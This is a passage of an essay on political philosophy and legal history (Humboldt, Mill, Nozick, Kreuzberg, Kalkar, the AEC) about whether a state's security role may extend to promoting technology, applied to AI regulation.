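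- **A right must be at stake.** The action has to threaten someone's property or freedom, without or against that person's will. Offending people's religion or morals is not enough.
- **The victim must not have helped to bring the injury about.** If a bad argument misleads a listener, the listener could have resisted it.
- **The danger must justify the restriction.** Officials have to weigh the size and probability of the injury against the freedom that the law would take away.

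He gives no formula for weighing freedom against security. The state would restrict freedom too much if it acted on every possible injury, and would fail to protect people if it waited until injury was certain. He distrusts calculations of probability and wants a restriction only when past experience and present circumstances together make it seem indispensable. But he doesn't expect the state to wait to see whether people will take proper care, since officials can judge only from the outside. Where the danger looks urgent, he thinks the state must restrict "actions in themselves harmless".

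This is a considerable power for such a small state, and Humboldt limits it elsewhere. He would have the state test doctors who volunteer and publish the names of those who pass, but let everyone else practise too. In the terms used earlier, he wants an evaluator for doctors rather than a regulator. His reasoning depends on patients being free to choose their doctor, so it does not extend to a laboratory whose accident would harm people across town.

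Humboldt is also more cautious about letting the state prevent crimes than about letting it prevent accidents. In a later chapter, he lets the state remove opportunities for crime only to stop crimes that someone has already resolved to commit. That limit is hard to reconcile with compulsory screening of everyone who uses a protein-design model, since most users have no criminal plans. His view fits more easily with a rule against leaks from the company's own laboratory.

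He thinks it would be best if people made such rules themselves. Enlightened neighbours could agree that a dangerous manufacture should happen only in certain places or at certain times, or not at all. People keep such agreements more faithfully because they made them and feel the benefits. If the danger affects only one town and everyone there wants a restriction lifted, the state should lift it and punish only injuries caused deliberately or negligently.

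### Mill on poisons and bridges

Humboldt's book had a significant impact on John Stuart Mill, according to Liberty Matters, an online forum on the history of liberal thought. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues for the harm principle, under which society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never merely for that adult's own good.

Under Mill's principle, harm to others is necessary to justify interference, but not always sufficient. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the other candidates, for example, but Mill thinks society shouldn't prevent this. He counts the risk of harm as well as actual damage. His test of harm is closer to Humboldt's test of rights than it looks, because Mill is mainly concerned with interests that he thinks society should treat as rights.

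In his last chapter, *Applications*, Mill says the authorities may stop a person who is evidently preparing a crime. But he thinks governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

Mill's main example is poison. If people used poisons only for murder, the state could rightly ban them. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, so a ban would affect honest buyers. He would therefore accept warning labels and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejects a general requirement for a doctor's certificate, because it would make poisons expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get.

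The managed access that Carter and Butchello propose for biological AI tools resembles Mill's register of poison sales, but with more checks before people get access. A register works largely because a poisoner knows that the police can trace the sale. That deterrent is much less reassuring when a single misuse could kill thousands of people, or when the culprit doesn't expect to survive it. Mill's preference for light measures makes sense for arsenic partly because arsenic kills few people at a time.

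He also imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. This rule applies to people who risk their own lives, so it doesn't cover a developer who accepts a risk on behalf of a whole city. Warning the developer would not protect the city.

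The harm principle limits compulsion, so it doesn't directly rule out a research grant. Mill treats government help as a separate question and gives other reasons for caution. Individuals often do the work better, they learn from doing it, and every new function adds to the government's power. A good enough case can outweigh these reasons. Someone who accepts the harm principle can therefore support state funding for vaccine research, though the principle alone doesn't settle whether the state should provide it.

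### Nozick on risks imposed on others

Robert Nozick defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have rights before any state exists, and that these rights constrain governments as well as individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Nozick saw that risk makes it much harder for a state to regulate simply by forbidding violations of rights and permitting everything else.

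Even Nozick's minimal state begins by prohibiting risky conduct. In his account, people without a government hire agencies to protect them, and one agency comes to dominate. A few independents still punish wrongdoers by their own methods, and they might punish the wrong person. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), his solution is that the dominant agency may prohibit this risky private enforcement but must compensate the people it restricts.

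Nozick pictures a boundary around each person, which others may not cross without consent. He asks why we don't let people cross it if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. Part of his answer is that allowing this would make people afraid. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month jumping at noises. Other people would be afraid too, and those who weren't injured would get no compensation for their fear. Also, no payment can make up for some injuries, and a person who crosses a boundary may be unable to pay for the damage.

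Forbidding every crossing the victim hadn't agreed to would be just as bad. People would then face punishment for pure accidents. Some valuable activities also put unknown people at risk, and nobody can ask permission from a person they can't identify.

The difficult question is how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. Nozick considers a single cutoff for expected harm. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *v* the cutoff, an action violates a person's rights when

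*p* × *H* ≥ *v*.

Under this rule, the maximum probability of harm you may impose on someone falls as the harm gets worse. If the cutoff is an expected loss of $100, for example, you could impose a 1% chance of losing $5,000, which is an expected loss of $50, but not a 1% chance of losing $20,000, which is an expected loss of $200.

Nozick acknowledges that he finds no principled way for his own natural-rights tradition to set the cutoff at which a risk violates someone's rights. In that tradition, stealing a single penny is a violation, so the cutoff can be no higher than an expected loss of one penny. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing $1 million already reaches it, so nearly everything people do near each other would be a violation.

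Small risks also add up. If a hundred developers each ran an independent 0.1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%. No single developer would be responsible for most of that danger, and banning all of them might be unnecessary, so someone has to decide which ones may go ahead. Nozick compares running trains with forcing passers-by to play Russian roulette using a gun with a great many chambers. Both could impose the same risk on each person, but we might allow the trains because they are valuable enough. He notes that a society without a central authority has trouble making such choices.

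He sees three ways to treat a risky action:

- Forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
- Permit it, provided that the person who does it compensates anyone whose boundary is actually crossed.
- Permit it, provided that the person compensates everyone who was exposed to the risk.

Paying everyone exposed to a risk looks fairest, but measuring each risk and making all the payments would cost an enormous amount. Paying only the victims is cheaper but works badly for deaths, since the victims can't receive the money. Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because everyone gains the same freedom. That agreement is a bad deal for children who die before they can use the freedom.

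Prohibiting a risky activity can harm people who would never have hurt anyone. A person with epilepsy might drive all his life without an accident, and a ban would make him pay for taxis in a society that depends on cars. Nozick argues that those who become safer should compensate people for such disadvantages, but only when the ban covers an ordinary activity that matters in people's lives. Training a giant AI model is hardly such an activity, so a company probably couldn't use his argument to demand compensation for an order to stop.

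### Bluntschli's reply

The nineteenth-century Swiss jurist Johann Kaspar Bluntschli thought that Humboldt had mistaken one duty of the state for all of them. Legal security, he wrote in *The Theory of the State*, "does not exhaust the end of the State". He saw Humboldt's narrower view as a product of its time. Eighteenth-century rulers used the general welfare to justify interfering in people's families, careers and incomes, and their opponents needed a limit to use against them. German law later developed its own limit on the police.

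Bluntschli says a nation also needs roads, canals, railways, and postal and telegraph services, which only the state can provide. It needs schools and scientific institutions too, which he would not leave to private whim or the Church. He argues that a state that ignored these needs would neglect the economy, let public spirit die and encourage its citizens to sue each other. He adds that Humboldt, as a Prussian minister, promoted the kind of state schools he had condemned in theory. This is embarrassing for Humboldt, but it doesn't show that his theory was wrong.

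Bluntschli does not want a state that pursues everybody's happiness either. He argues that people get most material goods through their own work, and that no government can supply talent or friendship. A state that tries to make everybody happy will become tyrannical, do the job badly and neglect its real duties. So he could support a public AI laboratory that met a common need without wanting a ministry to decide what all AI is for.

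Humboldt had already given his best answer, which is that great undertakings, including the prevention of famines and floods, need a single plan, but the plan doesn't have to come from the government. He argues that citizens who are free to make contracts could form national associations to do the work. People can leave or change an association, but they can hardly leave the state without leaving society. He accepts that progress might be slower this way, but thinks the results would be better for it.

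He also warns against combining security with other aims, because whoever provides security needs absolute power to do so and will extend that power to everything else they do.

The history of Britain's railways challenges both men's views. Private companies built them, so Bluntschli is wrong that only the state could. But the companies relied on Parliament to make unwilling landowners sell. Humboldt rejects such compulsion even with ample compensation, and would let one obstinate owner block an excellent project. His associations would also struggle to make people pay for basic research and other things that benefit them whether they pay or not.

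Bluntschli therefore has the stronger argument on whether the state may ever promote useful work, but Humboldt's warning still matters for deciding who should promote it. A company that needs a regulator's permission to release its model is unlikely to ignore hints about what research the regulator wants, so there is reason to have another body award the grants.

### When development itself is the danger

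None of these writers discussed a technology that might cause a disaster while people were still building it. Suppose a company plans to train an AI model that could escape its control and kill thousands of people, and experts' estimates of the chance range from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Nothing like it has happened before, and the danger would begin before the company had any customers.

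| Thinker | What could justify stopping the training? | May the state choose what AI is for? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbes | The sovereign's judgement that the people's safety requires it | Yes, by encouraging particular trades |
| Humboldt | A danger to others' rights that outweighs the loss of freedom | No |
| Mill | A definite risk of harm to others, if stopping it does more good than harm | Not by force for that reason alone; he is wary of state help but allows some |
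| Nozick | Too great a risk of crossing other people's boundaries, wherever the line is | No |
| Bluntschli | Legal security, which he accepts as one of the state's duties | Yes, where the nation has a common need that individuals cannot meet |

All five could support stopping the company. Humboldt is the hardest case, because he wants past experience to support a restriction and here there is none. But he also tells officials to consider the size of the injury and to act when the danger is urgent, and it would be strange if his state could prevent every kind of disaster except a new one. He would probably allow the stop but require officials to show why this model is dangerous, rather than point to a general worry about AI.

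His preferred alternative, private agreement, doesn't help much with AI. The neighbours in his example both run the dangerous trade and live beside it. AI companies can agree among themselves to be careful, as they did in the White House accord, but most of the people at risk are not parties to the agreement. A single town also could not waive the protection for everyone else.

The narrow view can therefore support very strong prevention. A state could forbid anyone to train such a model until they showed that they could contain it, even if that meant the ban never ended. But the state would have to let any company that met this condition go ahead, whether the company wanted to cure malaria or sell more shoes. Humboldt and Nozick would object only if officials kept the ban because they disliked the product, or lifted it for companies whose plans they preferred.

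This is harder to maintain when a company can reduce the danger but not remove it. Officials then have to decide how much risk to accept, and Nozick's train example suggests that the answer depends on what the activity is worth. If they consider that worth, they favour some purposes over others, and the FRONTIER Act's benefit test has the same problem.

Humboldt's own test avoids this because it weighs danger against lost freedom rather than against the usefulness of the product. It treats two companies that impose the same risk alike, whatever they make. But it also gives no independent weight to an invention's usefulness. If a patient dies because a safety rule delayed a drug, Humboldt's state has not failed in any duty it owed him. A regulator who followed Humboldt strictly could therefore block more inventions than one who was allowed to consider cures.

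## How have law and practice drawn the limits of the state's security function?

Humboldt was attacking the way the German states of his day were actually governed. "Police" (*Policey*) then meant almost all of domestic administration, and its officials looked after prosperity as well as public order. German lawyers later narrowed the word to **danger prevention** (*Gefahrenabwehr*). Under this idea, which a case about a block of flats made famous, police may act only to avert a danger and not to promote welfare.

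### When police meant prosperity

In the mid-eighteenth century, Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi helped to make police science an academic subject, which taught future officials how to run a country. In a passage that Goethe University Frankfurt has set its law students, he defined police broadly as every domestic measure that could secure and increase a state's wealth, make better use of its strength or promote the happiness of the community. That included trade, mining, forestry and the economy of town and country. In his narrower sense, police meant whatever civil life needed to be in good order, above all discipline.

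Durner's *Kreuzbergerkenntnis* describes a system in which officials enforced rules on customs duties, weights and measures, crafts and morals. A baker who sold undersized rolls could be chained at the town pillory. Rulers decided for themselves what the public good required, with no basic rights or separation of powers to restrain them. Nobody needed to ask whether a rule protected people or steered the economy, because the same officials could do either.

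The French philosopher Michel Foucault discussed police science in lectures in 1978 and 1979. In his account, police aimed to strengthen the state by improving people's lives, so its concerns included the size of the population and people's diet, health and work. He pointed out that Justi gave police the positive task of fostering life, and gave "politics" the negative task of fighting enemies at home and abroad. Most people today would expect the police to have the negative task.

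Foucault explained the change partly through the grain trade. French officials had tried to prevent food shortages by holding down prices and restricting sales. Eighteenth-century economists replied that low prices discouraged farmers from growing grain, and that freer trade would feed people better. Governments gradually left more to markets, and police came to mean the suppression of disorder. In Foucault's account, governments still pursued prosperity, but by other means, such as economic policy and public health. He relied heavily on treatises and regulations, which are better evidence of what rulers wanted than of what their officials achieved.

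### The view from the Kreuzberg

Prussia's General Code of 1794, drafted under the jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez, contained a much narrower definition. German History in Documents and Images' *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten* notes that an earlier version, from 1791, alarmed the king and his advisers, especially where it limited government by royal decree. Such limits looked dangerously radical during the French Revolution.

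Section 10 of part II, title 17 gives the police the task of taking the measures necessary to preserve public peace, security and order, and to avert dangers facing the public or its individual members. The section doesn't mention prosperity.

For a long time this made little difference. Durner doubts that the drafters meant the section to give the police power to act, and some historians think it only separated police matters from criminal justice. As the political climate turned conservative, officials read "public order" as "public welfare" and kept intervening in nearly every part of life.

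The change came from a dispute about the Kreuzberg, a hill near Berlin with a national monument, dating from 1821, to those who died in the wars against Napoleon. The authorities had made the monument taller in 1878. To protect it, the Berlin police headquarters ordered in March 1879 that new buildings nearby be low enough to preserve both the view from the foot of the monument and the view of the monument. The headquarters could set the details separately for each building.

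The owner of a nearby plot then applied to build a four-storey house. The police refused because it would spoil the view of the monument, and he sued. The Prussian Higher Administrative Court decided the case on 14 June 1882, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If the police could set the details case by case, they would have unlimited discretion over what people did with their land. The law treated property as inviolable, so the court had to check carefully whether the order had a legal basis.
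2. The court could do this because it had already claimed, two years earlier, the power to review police orders.
3. The police could rely only on their legal task of keeping order and averting danger. The interior ministry had traditionally taken "public order" to include the whole common good, but the words didn't mean that. The drafters of the Code had also considered adding "public prosperity" to the list and had deliberately left it out.
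4. A grossly disfiguring building might disturb public order. A building that upset the architectural harmony, or blocked some of the view, did not.
5. The order was therefore invalid, and the owner won. If the state wanted to restrict building for the sake of a view, the legislature would have to pass a special law.

The court objected to the police protecting monuments under a general power to keep order, not to the protection itself. Legislators eventually passed laws for such purposes, and planning law and monument protection became separate fields. Germany kept its welfare state, but its officials needed a specific law for each purpose.

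The same rule would leave an AI regulator with considerable power. Under a general duty to avert danger, the regulator could stop a company from releasing a model that helped people make weapons. But it couldn't make the company work on medicine instead unless parliament passed a new law allowing that. This is roughly the line between a safeguard mandate and a directive mandate.

Later decisions settled what counts as a danger, whom the police may act against and how severe their measures may be. Prussia put much of this into a police statute in 1931, and German states still have general clauses much like the one from 1794. Durner regards the 1882 Kreuzberg judgment as the real breakthrough for the rule of law in policing, though he notes that some legal scholars qualify this view because the court had decided an almost identical case similarly two years earlier. Germany finished reducing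 the tasks of the police only in the second half of the twentieth century.

### The American police power

American law used the word "police" too, but courts gave it a much wider meaning. In the leading case, *Commonwealth v. Alger* (1851), Cyrus Alger had built a wharf in Boston harbour past the line where Massachusetts banned building. Chief Justice Shaw accepted that, under a colonial ordinance from the 1640s, owners of land on the shore also owned the tidal flats in front of it. Nobody claimed that Alger's wharf got in the way of ships.

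Alger lost anyway, and the state owed him no compensation. Lemuel Shaw, the state's chief justice, reasoned that all owners hold property on the understanding that they won't use it to injure their neighbours or the community. He called the state's power to enforce this the police power. It allows the legislature to make reasonable laws "for the good and welfare of the Commonwealth", as quoted in *Public Health Law and Administration*. Shaw admitted that it was easier to see that the power existed than to say where it stopped. *State Police Power* credits him with the framework for later American decisions.

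Shaw's examples in *Commonwealth v. Alger* were mostly about danger. The state could keep gunpowder out of warehouses near homes, for instance, or limit the height of wooden buildings in crowded areas. The Prussian judges could have accepted both rules. It was harder to explain why Alger had to obey when his own wharf did no harm. Shaw answered that people need a definite rule that everyone can know in advance, even if it catches some harmless cases. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the same justification, and it also burdens developers whose large models are safe.

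The Prussian and Massachusetts cases are compatible. The Berlin rule was a police order, and the Prussian court confined the police to security but left the legislature free to protect the view by law. In the Boston case, which concerned a statute, Shaw was discussing what a legislature could do. A country could therefore let its parliament pursue any public purpose and still hold its safety agency to averting danger.

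The historian William Novak showed in *The People's Welfare* (1996) how much Americans used this power in the nineteenth century, contrary to the common belief that their government mostly left people alone. States and towns set fire rules, inspected goods, licensed trades, controlled roads and rivers, restricted alcohol and imposed quarantines, and judges usually let them. Lawmakers and judges saw all this as looking after the people's welfare and felt little need to treat safety separately. Novak's evidence comes largely from statutes and court cases, so it shows what officials had authority to do better than it shows how often they did it.

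Some judges later tried to limit the police power. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court said that the power covered safety, health, morals and general welfare, and that courts had not attempted to define its exact limits. The majority then struck down a law that kept bakers from working more than ten hours a day. Massachusetts judges wrote in *In re Opinion of the Justices* that lawmakers could restrict people's freedom to work and make contracts for the sake of health, safety or morals, but for public welfare only "in a certain restricted sense". The Supreme Court abandoned the *Lochner* approach in the 1930s, partly because it had required judges to decide which economic policies were really about health.

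The police power also belongs to the states. Congress has no general police power, so it must rely on powers the Constitution lists, such as regulating commerce between states, spending money and providing for defence. This later encouraged the federal government to direct technology in the name of security.

### Kalkar and the risk that remains

Danger prevention works best when experience shows what leads to harm, as it did with fires in wooden buildings. But nuclear engineers in the 1970s had to assess accidents that had never happened, at reactors that had not yet operated.

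On 18 December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is designed to produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. He lost in the local court, but the higher administrative court in Münster shared some of his concerns. In August 1977 it took the view that the licensing rules were unconstitutional as far as they allowed fast breeders, according to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*. The judges thought that a technology with such serious consequences needed more specific rules from parliament, and they referred the question to the country's constitutional court.

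In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the choice would so deeply affect citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But the court found that parliament had already made that choice in the Atomic Energy Act, which promoted nuclear energy and included fast breeder reactors. It held that parliament didn't have to state separately that it accepted the risks of these reactors.

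The court defended this fairly mild requirement partly by pointing out that Kalkar was only a prototype. Parliament would decide about large-scale use in the 1990s at the earliest, and judges had no legal standard for predicting whether breeders would prove useful or harmful. If new dangers became likely, the legislature would have a duty to act. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a prototype model can become widely used as soon as somebody publishes or steals its weights, and parliament might have little left to decide by the time it re-examined its choice.

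The Münster judges also thought the licensing rules were too vague. The Act required "every necessary precaution" in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, but didn't explain what that meant for a breeder reactor. The constitutional court compared three ways a law can tie safety to technical progress.

| Wording of the law | What officials look at | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
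| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practising engineers accept | Falls behind new technology |
| State of the art | Advanced practice, even if it isn't yet generally accepted | Officials and judges find the facts harder to establish |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | The latest science as well as current engineering | Officials must work hardest to keep up |

The Atomic Energy Act uses the last of these. The court held that fixed rules would have made people less safe because nobody could keep them up to date. It therefore accepted some legal uncertainty, and described the open wording as a "dynamic protection" of basic rights. According to the full judgment, this wording means that the authority must refuse the licence if current science shows that a protection is needed, even if engineers cannot yet build it.

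A licence still doesn't require proof that nothing will go wrong. The court held that the chance of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still when the possible harm is greater. Nozick's cutoff also falls as the possible harm grows, and neither he nor the court gave a number. The court left the authorities to decide how much risk was acceptable, because they were better placed than parliament to adjust safety measures as knowledge changed.

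Lawyers call the risk that remains the residual risk (*Restrisiko*). According to Rybski, citizens must accept this risk as part of living in a society, as long as the law on nuclear energy meets the conditions in the Kalkar judgment. He describes the idea as controversial, though the court has applied it consistently. One reason for the controversy is that the farmer near the reactor bears more of the risk than someone in Munich, and the judgment gives him no compensation for it.

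The Kalkar test would be demanding if applied to AI. The previous section described a model that might escape its developer's control. A regulator could hardly call that a residual risk while serious scientists put the chance of disaster at one in ten, so it would have to refuse permission even if no company knew how to make the model safer. But once a company had taken every precaution that science required, the regulator couldn't refuse permission under this test merely because it disliked the product.

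In 1982 a parliamentary inquiry was still divided about whether to start the Kalkar reactor. The majority and minority made separate recommendations in its interim report, the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982). Builders finished the plant in 1985, but it never received an operating licence, and the project ended in March 1991. In *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder*, Marth says the reasons were political and blames the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had turned against nuclear power. He worked at the Karlsruhe research centre where the project had started, so he isn't a neutral witness. If he is right, politicians who couldn't change the national law used safety licensing to reject the technology. Careful wording in a statute doesn't fully prevent this, because an official who wants to block something can keep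 asking for more evidence.

### Directing industry in the name of defence

In the United States, the National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency, and put the armed forces under one secretary. That same year, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme. Over the following decades, agencies like these influenced which technologies American companies developed, mostly by funding the work.

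The US military could order equipment that didn't exist yet, which gave companies a reason to invent it. Other agencies funded university research or invested in young companies. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, let the president decide who got scarce materials and make companies fill defence orders before others. It also let the government use loans and purchase commitments to expand production.

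Congress later widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence to include energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparation. In 2022, President Biden used the Act to support the manufacture of heat pumps. The 2023 executive order that made AI developers report their safety tests also relied on it, using a law for mobilising industry to impose a requirement meant as a safeguard.

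The American definition somewhat resembles how Prussian officials treated public welfare as a matter of public order. But Congress itself widened the definition, which is the kind of step the Kreuzberg court had demanded. Still, a definition this broad lets the president choose which industries to support, with few legal limits.

The political scientist Linda Weiss thinks security became the US government's main way of directing industry. In *America Inc.?* (2014), she credits American leadership in high technology to a "national security state", a network of agencies and partly public organisations that grew up around permanent readiness for war and the pursuit of technological supremacy. According to Lachmann (2014), in *Understanding the American State*, she traces nearly all major high-technology innovations since the Second World War to this network, in fields such as computers, aviation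 and biotechnology.

An important part of Weiss's explanation is that Americans' distrust of state control made government factories and laboratories politically difficult, so agencies worked through private companies and universities instead. She calls the result "governed interdependence". The agencies set technical problems and provided money, and companies could sell what they developed to the public as well as to the government.

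The historian Alex Roland writes in his review of *America Inc.?* that IBM built up its skill in computers partly by working on SAGE, a military system for early warning of air attack. He adds that the software behind Google Earth came from research supported by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment fund financed mainly by the CIA. Roland thinks appeals to national security, along with fear of Japanese competition, helped overcome conservative opposition to industrial policy.

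By the 1970s, many technology firms had lost interest in the arrangement because they didn't want a connection with the Vietnam War and civilian customers had become more profitable. Lachmann describes how the government won them back with projects that had both military and commercial uses, and with a simpler way to bid for contracts. Dostal (2014) explains in his review *America Inc?* that small grants of federal seed money also helped, by acting as an informal certificate that made private investors more willing to back a start-up.

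On the scale of powers, nearly all of this is support for chosen lines of work. Companies could usually say no, but the agencies still had a great deal of influence over which technologies got built, and most of that influence did not come from the power to forbid things.

The serious objection to Weiss is that her evidence may not show that American innovation depended on security. Her national security state includes the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which most people would call civilian agencies. If it covers that much of federal research, it will have had a part in most American inventions. Dostal finds no historical case studies of particular successes and failures, and questions whether innovation policies need a security state to be effective. Lachmann adds that Weiss assumes money will eventually produce significant innovation. He points to the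 war on cancer, which the government had funded for about half a century with, in his view, little result. The National Institutes of Health, which ran much of that programme, are part of Weiss's security state, so the example bears directly on her argument.

Weiss could reply that Congress would never have paid for so much research without the Cold War, even where civilian agencies did the work. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that security agencies were good at choosing which research to fund. Sponsors of an AI programme might win more support in Congress by calling it a defence project, but the programme could still back the wrong research.

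## What happened when one agency both promoted and policed a technology?

Humboldt thought that whoever provides security should not pursue other aims. In 1946, five consultants to the US State Department concluded nearly the opposite about atomic energy. They argued that a body that could only forbid things would be bad even at that, so an international authority should carry out the most dangerous work itself.

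David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chaired the group. Its best-known member was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the atomic bomb. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, so their plan is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design a system for inspecting countries that had promised not to build atomic weapons, but concluded that inspection alone wouldn't work.

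Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb are largely the same activity. If countries were allowed to make one but not the other, inspectors would have to follow uranium from the mine onwards and keep guessing what its owners meant to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. As well as checking instruments, the inspectors would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

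The consultants doubted that able people would take a job that consisted largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. Even able people would fall behind if they did nothing else. An inspector can't look for a factory that works on a principle she has never heard of, so the controlling body needed to do its own research to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it.

Their solution was an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. Inspection would still be vital, but much simpler. If a country started its own enrichment plant, nobody would need to work out why, because the plant itself would be the violation.

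The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI has a partial equivalent in the advanced chips that frontier models need, but a small protein-design model needs far fewer of them. The consultants also worried about rivalry between states, which a national regulator with legal power over companies can largely avoid. Their points about knowledge and staff apply to a national regulator too, and are part of the case for joint international AI projects.

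### Baruch's version and the agency that followed

The plan would have ended the United States' lead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that nearly everything that gave the country its favoured position would be gone within a period of years.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and work out controls afterwards. The Americans wanted the controls in place before they gave up their bombs. The Soviet government also objected to foreigners running part of its industry through an authority in which America's allies would probably have a majority.

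The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never carried out. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan. The plan's failure is weak evidence about whether one body could have done both jobs well, because the body was never created.

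The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, kept both tasks in a much weaker form, without owning the world's uranium or running its enrichment plants. Its statutory aims are to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that nobody uses its help for military purposes. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the agency also inspected the nuclear material of countries that had promised not to build weapons.

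Iraq showed that the consultants had been right about inspection. The agency's inspectors regularly visited the material that Iraq declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, an American method from the Second World War that most experts thought obsolete. The inspectors had missed the programme because they had too little access, not because the agency also had a duty to promote nuclear power. From 1997, the agency asked governments for more access.

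Promoting nuclear technology may even make inspection easier, because many governments accept inspectors partly in return for technical help. But that help also spreads some skills that could be used to build nuclear weapons, which gives inspectors more to watch for.

### A reactor near Detroit

In 1954, a new US law told one domestic agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. This dual mandate came on top of the AEC's weapons work, which had been the main purpose of the government monopoly it had run since the war. Congress opened the field to private companies mainly because it feared losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union, not because the country was short of electricity, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the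 agency that later replaced the AEC's regulators, but they give the AEC considerable credit.

Companies hesitated to invest because reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin a company. Commissioners at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worried that strict rules would put companies off altogether. Congress was also impatient, and in 1956 it narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself.

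In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet had enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was under review, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

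The regulatory staff were more optimistic than the outside experts, because the companies had promised further tests. In August the commissioners granted a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, explained that the commissioners would not ordinarily do this before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, the AEC refused to give it to him.

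This is an especially clear example of promotion changing a safety decision. Walker and Wellock observe that officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than that companies would build reactors. Economists who study agencies with several goals would expect officials to favour the goal with more visible results.

The permit only allowed construction, however, and the companies still had to satisfy the AEC before they could operate the plant. The Supreme Court upheld this two-step procedure in 1961. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The metal came from a part the builders had added to make the reactor safer. The accident therefore supports the experts' general view that people didn't understand the design well enough, but it doesn't show that a stricter regulator would have prevented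 this failure.

### Why the two jobs stayed together

The Detroit permit prompted Congress's atomic energy committee to consider separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Its staff advised against them for now, chiefly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. The consultants of 1946 had said much the same about inspectors. Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and made the safety experts' reports public. The AEC disliked these reforms, but Congress attached them to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provided accident insurance the agency badly wanted. Under the Act, the government added $500 million of coverage to the $60 million that private insurers offered for each reactor.

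The outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had mixed feelings about a split. In *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1960), they recommended separating promotion from safety "at the highest level practicable", but keeping both within the AEC for the present. They wanted the safety staff to have direct access to the AEC's safety research and some influence over it. In *Joint Committee's Staff Study on Improving the AEC Regulatory Process* (1961), they added that most of the country's nuclear expertise was in the AEC and its contractors, and that a regulator in the same agency could use it most effectively.

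In 1961 the AEC did roughly what they suggested. It put the regulators under their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, and two years later it moved the regulators to a different town. But the same commissioners still decided what to license, what to promote and how to spend the research budget.

That last power mattered when reactors grew. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering plants of up to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200 megawatts. In a small reactor, engineers expected the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. A task force found in 1967 that they couldn't count on this in large reactors. Safety there depended on emergency systems, which hardly anyone had tested, to flood the core with water if a pipe broke.

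The AEC had planned a test reactor for this purpose, but it diverted money from the project to the breeder programme despite complaints from its regulators and outside experts. Weak management and design changes also delayed the tests. Smaller experiments in 1970 and 1971 produced an alarming result that nobody had predicted. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching a simulated core, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe. The simulated core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, so the test proved little about real plants.

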